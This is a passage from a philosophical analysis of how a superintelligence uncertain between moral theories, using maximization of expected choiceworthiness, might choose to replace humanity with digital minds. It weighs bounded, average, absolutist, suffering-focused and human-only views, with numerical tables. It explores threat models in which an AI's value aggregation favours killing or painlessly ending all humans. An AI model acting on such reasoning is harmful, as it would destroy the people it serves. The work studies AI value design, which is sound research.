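The view also assumes that barely good experiences can light only a small part of the landscape. No number of barely contented minds could then outweigh a varied, flourishing world, so the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill openly defends this assumption partly by appealing to its results.

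### How much the last star matters

Whether the view protects humans depends on how far away the limit is. Suppose, for example, that value rises as $n/(n+K)$, where $n$ is the number of stars surrounded by varied digital minds and $K$ is the number that would bring value halfway to its limit. The last star is then worth $K^2/(n+K)^2$ times as much as the first. The table uses $n = 10^{22}$ and starts from the earlier figure of $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ digital minds around the Sun for each living human.

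| Stars needed to get halfway to the limit ($K$) | Value of the last star compared with the first | Lives' worth of value forgone per human if humans keep the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{10}$ | $10^{-24}$ | 0.0000000024 |
| $10^{16}$ | $10^{-12}$ | 2,400 |
| $10^{22}$ | 1/4 | $6 \times 10^{14}$ |
| $10^{28}$ | about 1 | $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ |

In the first row, a superintelligence that held this view could give all 8 billion humans the whole Sun and lose only about 19 lives' worth of value in total. In the last two rows, the limit is too high to help.

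MacAskill's preferred version may be closer to the bottom of the table. He suggests that a nearly perfect world would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. In one example, a type gets halfway to its limit after trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas. Together these figures imply about $10^{60}$ lives or experiences. At $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ minds per star, $10^{22}$ stars would support $1.9 \times 10^{54}$ century-long lives in a billion years, about two millionths of the number needed. If each second of experience counts separately, the same minds would reach $10^{60}$ in about 170,000 years. MacAskill wants a distant limit so that the view agrees with the total view in ordinary situations, but a distant limit also makes the last star more valuable.

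Even a low limit gives humans no special status, because on this view value depends on the variety of experiences. Experiences are the same type if they feel the same, so a simulated childhood could count as the same type as a human one. The experiences of the roughly 100 billion people who have already lived count too. A superintelligence could therefore preserve humanity's contribution to this variety by keeping a few people alive, or none if it simulated them well enough.

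The view would have stranger results if it counted whole lives instead of experiences. MacAskill points out that it would then favor a small benefit to someone with a very unusual life over a larger benefit to someone worse off whose life resembled many others. This is a major reason he prefers to count experiences.

### Replies to the critics

*The Saturation View: responses to the comments* (May 2026) gives MacAskill's reply to some readers of the draft who thought that a universe of identical blissful copies would be best. He asks them to imagine choosing between a very long life of many wonderful experiences and one that repeats their best moment forever. He thinks many people would choose variety even if they could never get bored. If the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, as utilitarians often argue, the same preference should apply across lives.

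Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that anyone who thinks art, knowledge or nature has value in itself must also accept some changes like that. He again compares the choice to one within a single life, where making a moment slightly worse is not a real objection if the life as a whole is richer. I find this reply more persuasive for someone planning her own life than for a superintelligence deciding who gets to live, because she benefits from the variety she chooses.

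Another reader worried about inequality. If a billion people live similar, moderately good lives, the view might imply that extra resources should go to one tycoon because the world has no tycoons yet. MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but only if the tycoon's life differs in kind from the others, since being better off does not by itself change an experience's type.

MacAskill also thinks that a second, exact copy of a blissful mind adds almost as much value as the first, and that the value of further copies falls only gradually. Changing a trivial detail, such as the color of an object in the background, does not restore the lost value, so a superintelligence couldn't get around the limit by making each mind slightly different. It could do so for as long as it found truly new kinds of experience, which MacAskill expects to include inhuman and alien forms of life. A future limited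 to human-inspired lives would therefore achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, however joyful and diverse it was.

One comment raises a problem for the Saturation View. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every possible experience already occurs infinitely often, so value is already at its upper limit and nothing a superintelligence did could add to it. Forethought's draft considers accepting this result, or using numbers that include infinitesimals so that each new experience still adds an infinitely small amount of value. In either case, the Saturation View would have at most infinitesimal stakes under MEC, and any other theory with ordinary stakes would determine what happened to humans.

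### When the universe is already populated

Distant populations can matter even if the universe is finite. A simpler theory than the Saturation View might limit the total value of the universe, whatever kinds of lives it contains. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such a theory would be nearly linear in practice, because our civilization can change only a tiny part of that total, and a small enough piece of any smooth curve is close to a straight line. Suppose that aliens have filled $10^{30}$ stars with happy lives and that value has nearly reached its limit. If total value follows the formula $n/(n+K)$, where $n$ is the number of such stars and $K$ is a constant, the last of our $10^{22}$ stars adds about 99.999998 percent as much value as the first.

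All our actions have tiny effects compared with the limit, but the limit reduces the loss of human well-being and the gain from digital minds by nearly the same proportion. Within the theory, their ratio is therefore almost the same as on the total view. How strongly such a theory supports Replace under MEC depends on whether it matches rival theories on the value of a life in this crowded universe or on the value of a life in an empty one.

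The average view behaves in a similar way. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, consider the "background population", everyone who will exist whatever the agent chooses. If it contains $Z$ individuals with average welfare $c$, then adding $n$ individuals with average welfare $w$ changes the overall average by

$$\frac{n(w-c)}{Z+n} \approx \frac{n(w-c)}{Z} \quad \text{when } Z \text{ is much larger than } n$$

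Since $Z$ is fixed, the change is almost proportional to $n(w-c)$, the value of the new population on a critical-level view with critical level $c$. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the average view and that critical-level view give the same ranking whenever the background population is large enough. They prove the same for variable value views, which otherwise give additional people less and less weight.

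They illustrate the effect with a choice between raising the welfare of 10 billion people from 1 to 1.5 and securing a future population of $10^{17}$ with welfare 2. The background population has an average welfare of zero.

| Background population | Value of the future population compared with the benefit to people now, on the average view |
|---|---|
| None | about 2 times |
| $10^{13}$ | about 4,000 times |
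| $10^{20}$ | about 40 million times |

With the largest background, the average view gives nearly the same ratio as the critical-level view. The background may be this large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, or $5 \times 10^{20}$ vertebrates in the last 500 million years. If each mammal counts in proportion to its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the figure for mammals is still about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$.

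In the choice between Replace and Reserve, the background also includes all the digital minds outside the humans' share. If they outnumber everyone else, their average welfare becomes the critical level. Another star's worth of equally happy minds would then add nothing, while any less happy human would lower the average. The average view would favor Replace, but only by the total amount that 8 billion people fell short of that average. If aliens with an average welfare near zero greatly outnumbered the digital minds, the critical level would be near zero and each additional happy mind would count almost in full. Credence in the average view would then strengthen the astronomical case for Replace.

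A defender of the average view could tell agents to consider only the populations they can causally affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this abandons the idea of making the world as a whole better. The restriction can also set two agents with the same values against each other. Suppose the first agent must create either one person with welfare 0, who will die before the second agent acts, or one with welfare −1, who will still be alive then. The second agent then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6.

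If the person at 0 has already died, the second agent ignores that life and creates the single person at 6, so the overall average is 3. If the unhappy person is alive instead, the second agent creates the three people at 5 to raise the average, and the overall average is 3.5. The first agent therefore creates the unhappy person, even though both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, for an overall average of 3.75.

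### Limiting the difference a civilization makes

The limit could instead apply to the difference our civilization makes, so that the number of aliens would not affect how much our last star matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that this works only if the limit is low enough for our civilization to approach it. If a few million stars were enough to approach it, one more would hardly matter, and humans could keep the Sun.

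However, difference-making views can prefer a stochastically dominated option. For example, other civilizations might be equally likely to have filled 0, 1 or 2 galaxies with happy lives. Our safe option adds one galaxy. Our risky option adds four if the others have filled none, and otherwise adds nothing.

| | Probability 1/3 | Probability 1/3 | Probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies filled by others | 0 | 1 | 2 |
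| Total with the safe option | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total with the risky option | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose we would otherwise end up with 0, 1 or 2 galaxies, each equally likely. A safe option adds one galaxy in every case. A risky option adds four if we would otherwise have none, and adds nothing in the other two cases. If we value adding $x$ galaxies at $x/(x+1)$, which can never exceed 1, the safe option has an expected value of 1/2 and the risky one about 0.27, so we choose the safe one. Yet the risky option offers better overall prospects, because it gives equal chances of ending up with 1, 2 and 4 galaxies, while the safe one gives equal chances of 1, 2 and 3.

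*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas et al., 2022) shows that being risk-averse about the difference one makes oneself has this flaw, and can also lead a group to defeat its own aims. To adapt the paper's example, suppose three civilizations each choose between filling one galaxy for certain and a one-third chance of filling four, and exactly one of the three gambles would succeed. If they all gamble, they fill four galaxies in total. But because each is risk-averse about its own difference, each takes the certain option, and together they fill three.

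*Better difference-making views* suggests ways to fix such views. One is to sort each option's possible results from worst to best before comparing them. In the table, this means comparing 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 2 and 4, which favors the risky option. Another fix is to stop treating inaction as the automatic baseline.

The baseline also matters for humans. If the superintelligence measures the difference it makes relative to Halt, Replace and Reserve can both be so close to the limit that the humans' star adds almost no value. If it has already settled the other stars and measures from Reserve, the humans' star is the first addition and counts at the full rate.

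### Suffering under a limit

A theory that limits value also needs a rule for combining good and bad lives. It can apply the limit to the total good and the total bad separately and then subtract the bad from the good, or it can subtract first and apply the limit to the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare producing 10 units of good and 1 of bad with producing 5 units of good and no bad. The table shows the calculation, using $x/(x+1)$ for both good and bad.

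| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Limit applied separately | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Limit applied to the net amount | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

If the limit applies to good and bad separately, small amounts of suffering become extremely important. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a good society around one star gets at least halfway to the limit and that bad lives count as much as good ones. On these assumptions, a civilization of $10^{22}$ stars would lose at least half of the possible value if one part in $10^{22}$ of its resources went into bad lives instead of good ones.

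An upper limit on value can work against the people it seemed to protect. Once the universe is full of happy digital minds, the happiness of 8 billion humans adds almost no value, but their pain still counts almost in full. A superintelligence could cure most diseases and prevent most violence, but any suffering that remained would be a reason to replace humans painlessly with minds that never suffered.

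Subtracting the bad from the good avoids this problem but allows a tiny change to transform the value of the future. If a million galaxies of suffering were exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness to make the whole no better than extinction, adding one good society around one star could make the future mostly great. If happiness far exceeded suffering, the deaths of all humans would barely change the future's value, whether or not those people suffered.

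To avoid fanaticism about suffering, the theory may also need a limit on how bad outcomes can get. But with such a limit, once there is enough suffering, adding more makes the world hardly any worse. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against the Saturation View. He shows that the problem affects any theory that limits how bad things can get and maximizes expected value. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or already full of suffering. One option would add a barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is not. Under such a theory, the agent should take this option if the existing suffering is close enough to the limit.

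If value has an upper limit but no lower limit, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a much larger chance of a wonderful one. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that theories of this kind may therefore favor extinction. A superintelligence that followed such a theory would gain little by settling more stars, while risking a great loss if it made digital minds suffer by mistake. It might prefer Halt to both of the other options, but the same concern about suffering would be a reason to let humanity die out.

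### Why credence in an unbounded theory is enough

Limits inside some moral theories do not stop MEC from choosing Replace while the agent has any credence in a theory without one. Let $s$ be its credence in a bounded theory on which Replace is worse than Reserve by at most $B$. Replace still wins when

$$pG > qL + sB$$

The limit keeps $B$ fixed, while $G$, the gain on the total view, grows with the number of stars and centuries at stake. Suppose the bounded theory has 98 percent credence, and total utilitarianism and a protective theory have 1 percent each. Let $B$ and $L$ both be a million lives per living human. If humans keep the whole Sun, the left side is $2.4 \times 10^{13}$ and the right side is about one million.

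If a bounded theory assigns nearly equal value to the options because the last star adds so little, it has almost no effect on the choice. A theory that came to attach less importance to replacing humans would therefore have less influence over whether humans survived.

Baker considers the argument that we can exclude unbounded theories altogether because a moral theory's scores represent what it would be fitting for an agent to want, and rational wants must have a limit. Baker replies that it seems rational to value each additional happy day equally and to be neutral about risks in pursuing them. Monton argues similarly about morality that however many orphans our choice already affects, we can always imagine one more, whose well-being matters just as much. These arguments may not prove that value is unlimited, but they make it hard to give the idea zero credence.

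MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a more hopeful possibility. Before learning what the universe was like, someone with an unbounded view of value would want the most influence in universes where far more value was possible than in ours, and she might trade away nearly all her influence here to get it. The unbounded view should then have little influence on what we do. But MEC doesn't include this kind of bargaining between theories, so designers would have to add it.

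### Capping how much the stakes count

A cap in the decision rule can restrain unbounded theories too. The agent first finds each option's choiceworthiness on each theory, then passes it through a function that levels off. Baker uses

$$U(x) = 100 \tanh(x/100)$$

$U(x)$ is close to $x$ when $x$ is small, and it always stays between −100 and 100. The table applies this function to Baker's earlier case, in which a high-stakes theory with credence 0.00001 gave Option B a million points.

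| | Moderate theory, after the cap | High-stakes theory, after the cap | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 9.97 | 5.00 | about 9.97 |
| Option B | 5.00 | 100 | about 5.00 |

B won by about 15 to 10 without the cap, but A wins once the cap is applied. A would still win if the high-stakes theory gave B an infinite score.

To apply the method to humans, we set Reserve at zero on both theories, let $k$ be one million, and replace both 100s in the function with a cap measured in lives per living human. These thresholds are illustrative.

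| Cap | Humans keep the whole Sun: Replace wins when $p/q$ exceeds | Humans keep 10 kilowatts each: Replace wins when $p/q$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ | 2,000 |
| 1 trillion | $10^{-6}$ | 2,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 0.76 | about 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 2.2 |

A low cap greatly improves humans' chances of keeping the Sun, but it weakens the case for leaving them a small reserve. Sparing humans at 10 kilowatts each means forgoing only 500 digital lives per person, and a cap of 1,000 barely reduces the value of those lives. The same cap cuts the wrong of killing someone from a million to 1,000. As a result, the superintelligence would replace everyone if it had 70 percent credence in total utilitarianism and 30 percent in the protective theory. Without the cap, it would spare them at the same credences.

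Baker's counterexample has the same defect. One theory puts ten times as much at stake as the other and is almost as likely to be true.

| | Theory 1 (49%) | Theory 2 (51%) | Expected score without the cap | Expected score with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100,000 | 0 | 49,000 | 49 |
| Option B | 0 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 51 |

Both theories' large scores are so far above 100 that the cap makes them equal. B then ranks higher because Theory 2 is slightly more likely, even though it seems clear that the agent should choose A. Baker notes that a different function would fix this case, but the same problem would return at higher stakes.

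The results also depend on where each theory's zero is. Adding a constant to all of a theory's scores doesn't affect MEC, but it does affect a capped rule. If Halt is scored zero instead of Reserve, total utilitarianism puts both Reserve and Replace far above the cap, so the difference between them almost vanishes. Even a very small credence in the protective theory would then be enough to save humans. Designers who chose a cap without choosing a zero would not know which result they were getting.

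Finally, the difficulty of weighing MEC against a cautious rule returns if, as Baker expects, the agent is also unsure how low the cap should be. Averaging across possible caps would favor the high ones. Suppose humans keep the whole Sun, $k$ is one million, and total utilitarianism is a thousandth as likely as the protective theory. A superintelligence gives 99 percent credence to a cap of 1,000 and 1 percent to a cap of one trillion. With the lower cap, Reserve leads by about 1,000 points for each unit of credence in the protective theory. With the higher cap, Replace leads by about a billion. After weighting, Replace wins by roughly 10 million to 1,000, although the superintelligence is 99 percent sure of a cap that would spare everyone.

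## Whether any theory that protects humans has equally large stakes

A limit on value in some theories leaves humans at risk as long as the superintelligence gives any credence to a theory without one. Humans would be safer if a theory that favored their survival also had stakes that grew without limit as available resources increased. Greaves and Ord knew of no serious candidate outside the critical-level family, but they considered only axiologies, not absolute duties. Large stakes are also not enough by themselves, because a theory with enormous stakes might favor replacement, or might protect the human species but not the people now alive.

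### Absolute prohibitions

Absolutists hold that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) cites Kant, who thought we must always keep our promises, and Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. If killing the innocent is wrong in this way, no number of digital minds could justify Replace.

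The obvious way to represent such a theory in MEC is to assign the forbidden act a value of minus infinity. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99 percent credence in utilitarianism, on which the lie is worth 9.99, and 1 percent in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is therefore minus infinity, so MEC requires Doug to let ten people die. If the theory instead treats killing as infinitely wrong, MEC forbids killing humanity at any credence in that theory above zero.

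However, minus infinity times any probability above zero is still minus infinity, so this kind of absolutism forbids every act that has any chance of breaking the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we may drive a friend to the airport despite a small risk of killing a pedestrian. Huemer also considers a version that forbids an act only when it is certain to break the rule. But almost nothing is certain, so this version would almost never forbid anything. It would allow even Replace if the machine gave a tiny probability to a few humans surviving.

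An infinite penalty for killing would stop a superintelligence from choosing Reserve as well as Replace, because building power plants or moving asteroids might kill someone. The machine would do whatever made it least likely ever to kill anyone. It might therefore encourage humans to stop having children, since there would be fewer people it could kill, and a prohibition on killing doesn't require it to keep the species going.

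The penalty also has to grow with the number of victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version in which an act scores −1 if it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and its consequences only break ties. If Reserve were already certain to kill one person by accident, both options would score −1, and the tie-breaker would favor Replace.

### Acceptable risks

An absolutist could instead set a limit on the acceptable risk of breaking the rule. Jackson and Smith (2006) raise a problem for this proposal in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier. For the absolutist, shooting a skier who intends to kill is right, but shooting one who is unaware of the danger is always wrong. Suppose the limit is 10 percent and each skier has a 6 percent chance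 of being innocent. You may then shoot either skier alone but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is $1 - 0.94^2$, or about 11.6 percent. Judging each shot separately does not help, because one bullet could hit both skiers, and whether you may shoot them should not depend on how many bullets you use.

One reply is to apply the limit to each potential victim instead of to the act as a whole, which would permit both shots. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the problem returns when several acts endanger the same person. The rule would also permit an act that exposes many people to a risk just below the limit, but forbid one that exposes a single person to a risk just above it. With a limit of 0.1 percent per person, a superintelligence could impose almost that much risk on all 8 billion humans and expect to kill nearly 8 million of them.

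Huemer discusses another version of absolutism, based on the doctrine of double effect. It forbids intentionally harming innocent people but allows harm that is a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good enough end. This would do little to protect humans from a superintelligence that takes their land and sunlight to run digital minds. The superintelligence doesn't need them to die, so their deaths would be a side effect of losing what they live on.

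Absolutism can also be represented with finite numbers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving lives is never worth more than 100 in total, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person scores −1,000. No number of lives can then justify a certain killing, but a large enough number can justify up to a 10 percent risk of killing someone. This handles everyday risks sensibly, but it gives up the infinite stakes that would have protected humans from swamping. The ceiling of 100 applies only within the absolutist theory. If saving the first life is worth 1 on both theories, total utilitarianism can still value saving $10^{25}$ lives at $10^{25}$, while the prohibition on killing enters the sum as a $k$ of 1,000.

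*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) tests the four leading models of absolutist decisions against five requirements, finds that none meets them all, and proposes "Filtered Maximization" instead. Under this model, the absolutist gives outcomes a separate "duty value" and uses it to filter out some acts. Such a filter could protect humans if the designers applied it before the superintelligence calculated anything. But MEC cannot apply a filter that belongs to only one of the theories under consideration. It requires a number for how bad it is to choose an act that the filter would remove.

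### Finite rights and their amplified copies

A right not to be killed that has finite weight protects humans only while their share of the resources is small, because its weight doesn't grow with that share. An amplified copy of a theory with such a right, which ranks options the same way but has higher stakes, could make up the difference. Suppose that humans keep the whole Sun, that total utilitarianism is one percent as likely as the protective theory, and that the weight of a killing, $k$, is normally 1,000. To save humanity, the average of $k$, weighted by credence across the protective theory and its amplified copy, has to reach 24 trillion. It would reach that if one millionth of the credence in the protective theory went to a copy amplified 24 quadrillion times.

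But total utilitarianism also has amplified copies. If each theory's amplified copies receive the same share of that theory's credence, both averages rise by the same factor and Replace again has the higher expected choiceworthiness. Amplification helps humans only if we have more reason to believe the amplified protective theory than the amplified utilitarian one.

One possible reason comes from human dignity. Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel argue that people have a special kind of value only if they have rights, which they lack under utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues respond that people have rights not to be killed, and equally strong rights to be saved, under one version of utilitarianism. But only someone who exists can have a right to be saved. If merely possible digital minds have no right to be created, dignity could make killing much worse without making the creation of happy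 minds much better. That would favor humans, but justifying a factor of 24 quadrillion would take much more argument. Digital minds would also have rights once they existed.

### Lives that count only if they are human

Someone could accept that the future has astronomical value but hold that only the lives of humans or our descendants contribute to it. The stakes would then grow with the number of stars settled and the number of centuries survived, as they do on the total view.

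The stakes under the two views would also be comparable in size. Digital minds could outnumber humans who filled the solar system by only about two million to one, so Replace has the higher expected choiceworthiness when total utilitarianism is more than about one two-millionth as likely as the human-only view. That threshold is still low, but more stars or centuries don't lower it further.

Humanity might also survive as software. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of minds scanned from human brains, with psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. Many of us would not regard this as extinction in the usual sense. If such minds count as human, the Sun could support $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ of them, and a total utilitarian would value them too. Suppose that minds designed for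 happiness are ten times as happy as the scanned ones. Replacing the scanned minds with these would then gain nine lives' worth of well-being for every human-descended life lost. Replace would have the higher expected choiceworthiness only if total utilitarianism were more than one ninth as likely as the human-only view.

This result is much better for humanity, but not for the people now alive. The ten kilowatts that keep one of us alive could run 500 scanned minds, so the view that values human descendants gives the superintelligence a reason to replace living people with scanned minds. Even if only biological humans count, the present population is less than a billionth of the $10^{19}$ who could live here each century. The superintelligence would need some of us as ancestors but would have little reason to look after the rest.

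The definition of humanity may also be broad enough to include the replacements. Mogensen suggests that we might care less whether future minds resemble ours than whether their values developed from ours in ways we could endorse. A superintelligence that started from human moral thought could then argue that its digital minds were humanity's heirs and that Replace was not extinction.

### Views that give priority to suffering

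According to Rozendal's *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* (2019), asymmetric views, which give bad lives more weight than good ones, can have unlimited stakes, just as the total view does. The extreme case is negative utilitarianism, on which more suffering makes an outcome worse and no amount of happiness makes up for it.

People actually hold such a view, and it would strongly oppose Replace if digital minds sometimes suffered. Suppose that one mind in a million is miserable. Filling the Sun's surroundings would then create about 2.4 billion miserable minds for each living human. If a miserable life is as bad as a happy one is good, Replace has the higher expected choiceworthiness only when total utilitarianism is more than a millionth as likely as the suffering-focused view. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of stars, because additional minds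 raise the stakes of both theories in proportion.

Negative utilitarianism opposes suffering, not the replacement of humans. If the superintelligence learned to build minds that never suffered, the remaining suffering would be ours, and Replace would be better than Reserve. Killing everyone painlessly and building nothing would be at least as good as Replace. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this problem in 1958 by imagining a weapon that could kill all humans instantly and painlessly. Mogensen notes that the argument overlooks other animals, whose suffering might continue without us. The theory recommends the end of every being that can suffer, which a superintelligence in control of everything might be able to bring about.

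A more moderate view is the *procreation asymmetry*, on which we should avoid creating people with bad lives but have no duty to create people with good ones. Its implications for digital minds depend on how it treats risk. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) discusses a rule that minimizes expected harm and counts a bad life as a harm. Suppose a coin toss will decide how well Eve's life goes if we create her. Her life will be worth 100 if the coin lands on heads or tails, and −1 if it lands on its edge. The rule forbids creating her, because not creating her carries no risk of harm.

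A superintelligence following this rule would not create digital minds if any of them might have a bad life, and its objection would grow with their number. But it would also object to having human children, for the same reason. Thomas finds that unacceptable and proposes instead that we may create people whose lives will be good in expectation. Carefully designed digital minds would meet this condition, which would remove the unlimited objection to creating them.

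### Neutrality about new lives

Many people think that creating happy people is morally neutral. Mogensen explains why this view may not protect the living, even though it counts harming them as bad and adding digital minds as no benefit. The numbers below are levels of lifetime well-being.

| | Existing person | Possible new person |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 5 | (never exists) |
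| Create someone with a barely good life | 5 | 1 |
| Create the same person and share equally | 4 | 4 |

The last outcome is better than the middle one, because the same people exist and their well-being is higher in total and equally distributed. The middle outcome is not worse than the first, because it only adds a life worth living. So the last outcome can't be worse than the first, even though the existing person is worse off and the only other change was supposed to be neutral. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it can cancel out bad things. With enough newcomers who gain enough, similar steps can offset much larger losses, possibly including the years that humans would lose under Replace.

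Thomas develops precise "soft" and "hard" versions of the asymmetry. On the soft versions, the good lives of additional people can cancel a harm to people who exist anyway, but can never create a duty to inflict it. On the hard versions, good additional lives can offset only bad additional lives.

We can apply both to a reserve of ten kilowatts per person that lasts one lifetime. Replace takes 40 years of life from each of 8 billion people, equivalent to 3.2 billion lives, and creates 4 trillion happy digital minds. On a soft version, the new minds cancel the whole loss, and the superintelligence may choose either option. On a hard version, the superintelligence has a reason worth 3.2 billion lives to choose Reserve, however many digital minds it could create. Thomas considers one of the soft versions the most natural in theory.

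### The value of humanity's survival

Some philosophers value humanity's survival for its own sake. G. A. Cohen defended the conservative attitude that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something better. Johann Frick applies this idea to humanity, which he considers valuable for its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, so his view directly opposes Replace.

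The stakes on this view don't grow with the number of stars, since there is only one humanity to lose. They can grow with time, however. Mogensen observes that a ranking of outcomes could give weight to how long valuable things last. Let each century of humanity's existence be worth $c$ lives. Supporting 8 billion people at ten kilowatts each means forgoing 4 trillion digital lives per century, so Replace wins when

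$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{c}{4 \times 10^{12}}$$

The length of the future cancels out, as it does not for a right not to be killed, which counts only once.

But humanity can survive without most of its members. Mogensen notes that the conservative attitude explains why many people want humanity to continue but don't want as many humans as possible. A population of 10,000 would use the resources of only 5 million digital minds. At equal credences, the superintelligence would preserve that population if a century of human existence were worth more than 5 million lives. For the superintelligence to have a reason to support everyone, $c$ would have to depend on the size of the population too, or the deaths would have to be wrong according to some other theory.

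It is also unclear that a superintelligence should feel this attachment. Cohen distinguished valuing something for its relation to oneself from valuing it as the particular thing it is. Humans have a reason of the first kind to care about humanity, which a machine may lack. Cohen also denied that unjust social arrangements deserved to be conserved merely because they had some good features, and Mogensen doubts that humanity, given its record, clearly deserves to be conserved by that standard. Extinction rates among mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians over the last 500 years are at least as high as the rates that produced earlier mass extinctions. A conservative superintelligence might therefore think that other species needed protection from us.

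Samuel Scheffler gives a different reason to care about humanity's survival. Much of what people do now, from cancer research to writing novels, would seem less worthwhile to them if they knew humanity would soon die out. This reason makes the importance of the future depend on the lives and attachments of people who already exist, so its stakes as a reason against Replace are limited. And if the replacement were sudden and unexpected, nobody would experience the loss of purpose.

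If humanity's value lies in its achievements, ending it early might be an improvement. Mogensen discusses the philosopher Thomas Hurka's suggestion that we should average excellence instead of adding it up. By that standard, Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been greater had he retired after *Apocalypse Now*. A long and comfortable human future could similarly lower humanity's average, and the stakes would be bounded whether or not it did.

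| View | Does it rank Reserve above Replace? | Do its stakes grow with the resources? | Whom does it protect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban on killing, with infinite weight | Usually, but not if it permits deaths as a side effect | They are infinite from the start | People alive now |
| Finite right not to be killed | Yes | No | People alive now |
| Amplified copy of that right | Yes | No, but they start much higher | People alive now |
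| Only human or human-descended lives count | Yes, unless the new minds count as human | Yes | A lineage, perhaps as software |
| Suffering counts above all | Only if the new minds would suffer more than humans | Yes | Nobody in particular |
| Creating happy lives is neutral (soft) | No, it may permit both | No | Nobody reliably |
| Creating happy lives is neutral (hard) | Yes, if the new lives are good | No | People alive now |
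| Humanity's survival matters in itself | Yes | With time, but not with the number of stars | A human population, possibly a small one |

### When both sides have infinite stakes

Only the absolute ban has infinite stakes and also protects people now alive. But if MEC allows one infinite value, it has to allow others. MacAskill and colleagues point out that in any real version of Doug's case, he should also give some credence to a view on which failing to save the ten people is absolutely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely wrong, and presumably some chance of being infinitely right, so the expected values are undefined, which "simply breaks MEC". A superintelligence using MEC could not then rank Replace, Reserve and Halt, and what happened to humans would depend on what it did when its decision rule failed to rank the options.

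Jacob Ross has suggested that the mistake is giving ordinary credence to such extreme theories. MacAskill and colleagues reply that having zero credence in a theory means being certain that no evidence could change one's mind. If all our intellectual peers accepted absolutism after long reflection, or God confirmed it, we would surely have some reason to believe it.

Baker considers a rule that avoids the paralysis. For each option, the agent subtracts the probability of an infinitely bad result from the probability of an infinitely good one, then chooses the option with the highest difference. Suppose the superintelligence has 5 percent credence in an absolute ban on killing and 1 percent in a theory on which replacing humans is infinitely good. Replace scores −0.04 and Reserve scores zero, so humans survive. If the two credences are swapped, Replace scores 0.04 and humans die. The superintelligence's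 other 94 percent credence has no effect on the result.

The rule protects humans especially well against total utilitarianism. On that view, an infinite number of happy minds would be infinitely valuable, but the humans' star would hardly affect the chance of creating them. If the chance is proportional to the number of stars, one star in $10^{22}$ adds at most $10^{-22}$ to it. With 50 percent credence in total utilitarianism, even a one-in-a-trillion credence in the absolute ban would save everyone.

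But building this rule into a powerful machine would be dangerous. Baker describes a choice between a certain, astronomically large good and a gamble that almost certainly produces enormous suffering. If the gamble has a tiny chance of an infinite good and an even smaller chance of an infinite evil, the rule requires the agent to take the gamble.

Using *surreal numbers* solves only part of the problem. They include an infinite number $\omega$ that behaves more like an ordinary number. Half of $\omega$ is less than $\omega$, and $\omega - \omega$ is zero, so expected values no longer become undefined when infinite gains and losses are combined. However, as Baker notes, any ordinary fraction of $\omega$ is still larger than every finite number, so theories with infinite stakes still dominate the rest. The surreal numbers also include $1{,}000\,\omega$ and $\omega^2$. An absolute ban with a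 weight of $\omega$ could therefore be outweighed by a theory with stakes of $\omega^2$, however unlikely that theory was. Some infinite theories would then swamp others, and the superintelligence would need a way to compare the sizes of their stakes.

Another method scores each option with a pair of numbers and uses the second only to break ties in the first. In Doug's case, absolutism counts lying in the first number and saving lives in the second. MacAskill and colleagues observe that utilitarianism can then be compared with absolutism in two ways. If the theories agree about the value of saving a life, the utilitarian benefits count only in the second number and can never justify a lie. The benefits count in the first number, and are weighed directly against the lie, if the theories instead agree about how bad lying is. Doug should give some credence to both versions of utilitarianism.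 On the figures MacAskill and colleagues use, he should lie as long as his credence in the second version is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism.

The same reasoning is very bad for humans. Suppose that one killing is equally bad under absolutism and total utilitarianism, and that under utilitarianism it is as bad as the loss of one happy life. The infinite ban then has the same effect as a finite right with $k = 1$, the weakest in the earlier tables. Even with a reserve of only ten kilowatts per person, maximizing expected choiceworthiness favors Replace if this version of utilitarianism is more than 1/500 as likely as absolutism.

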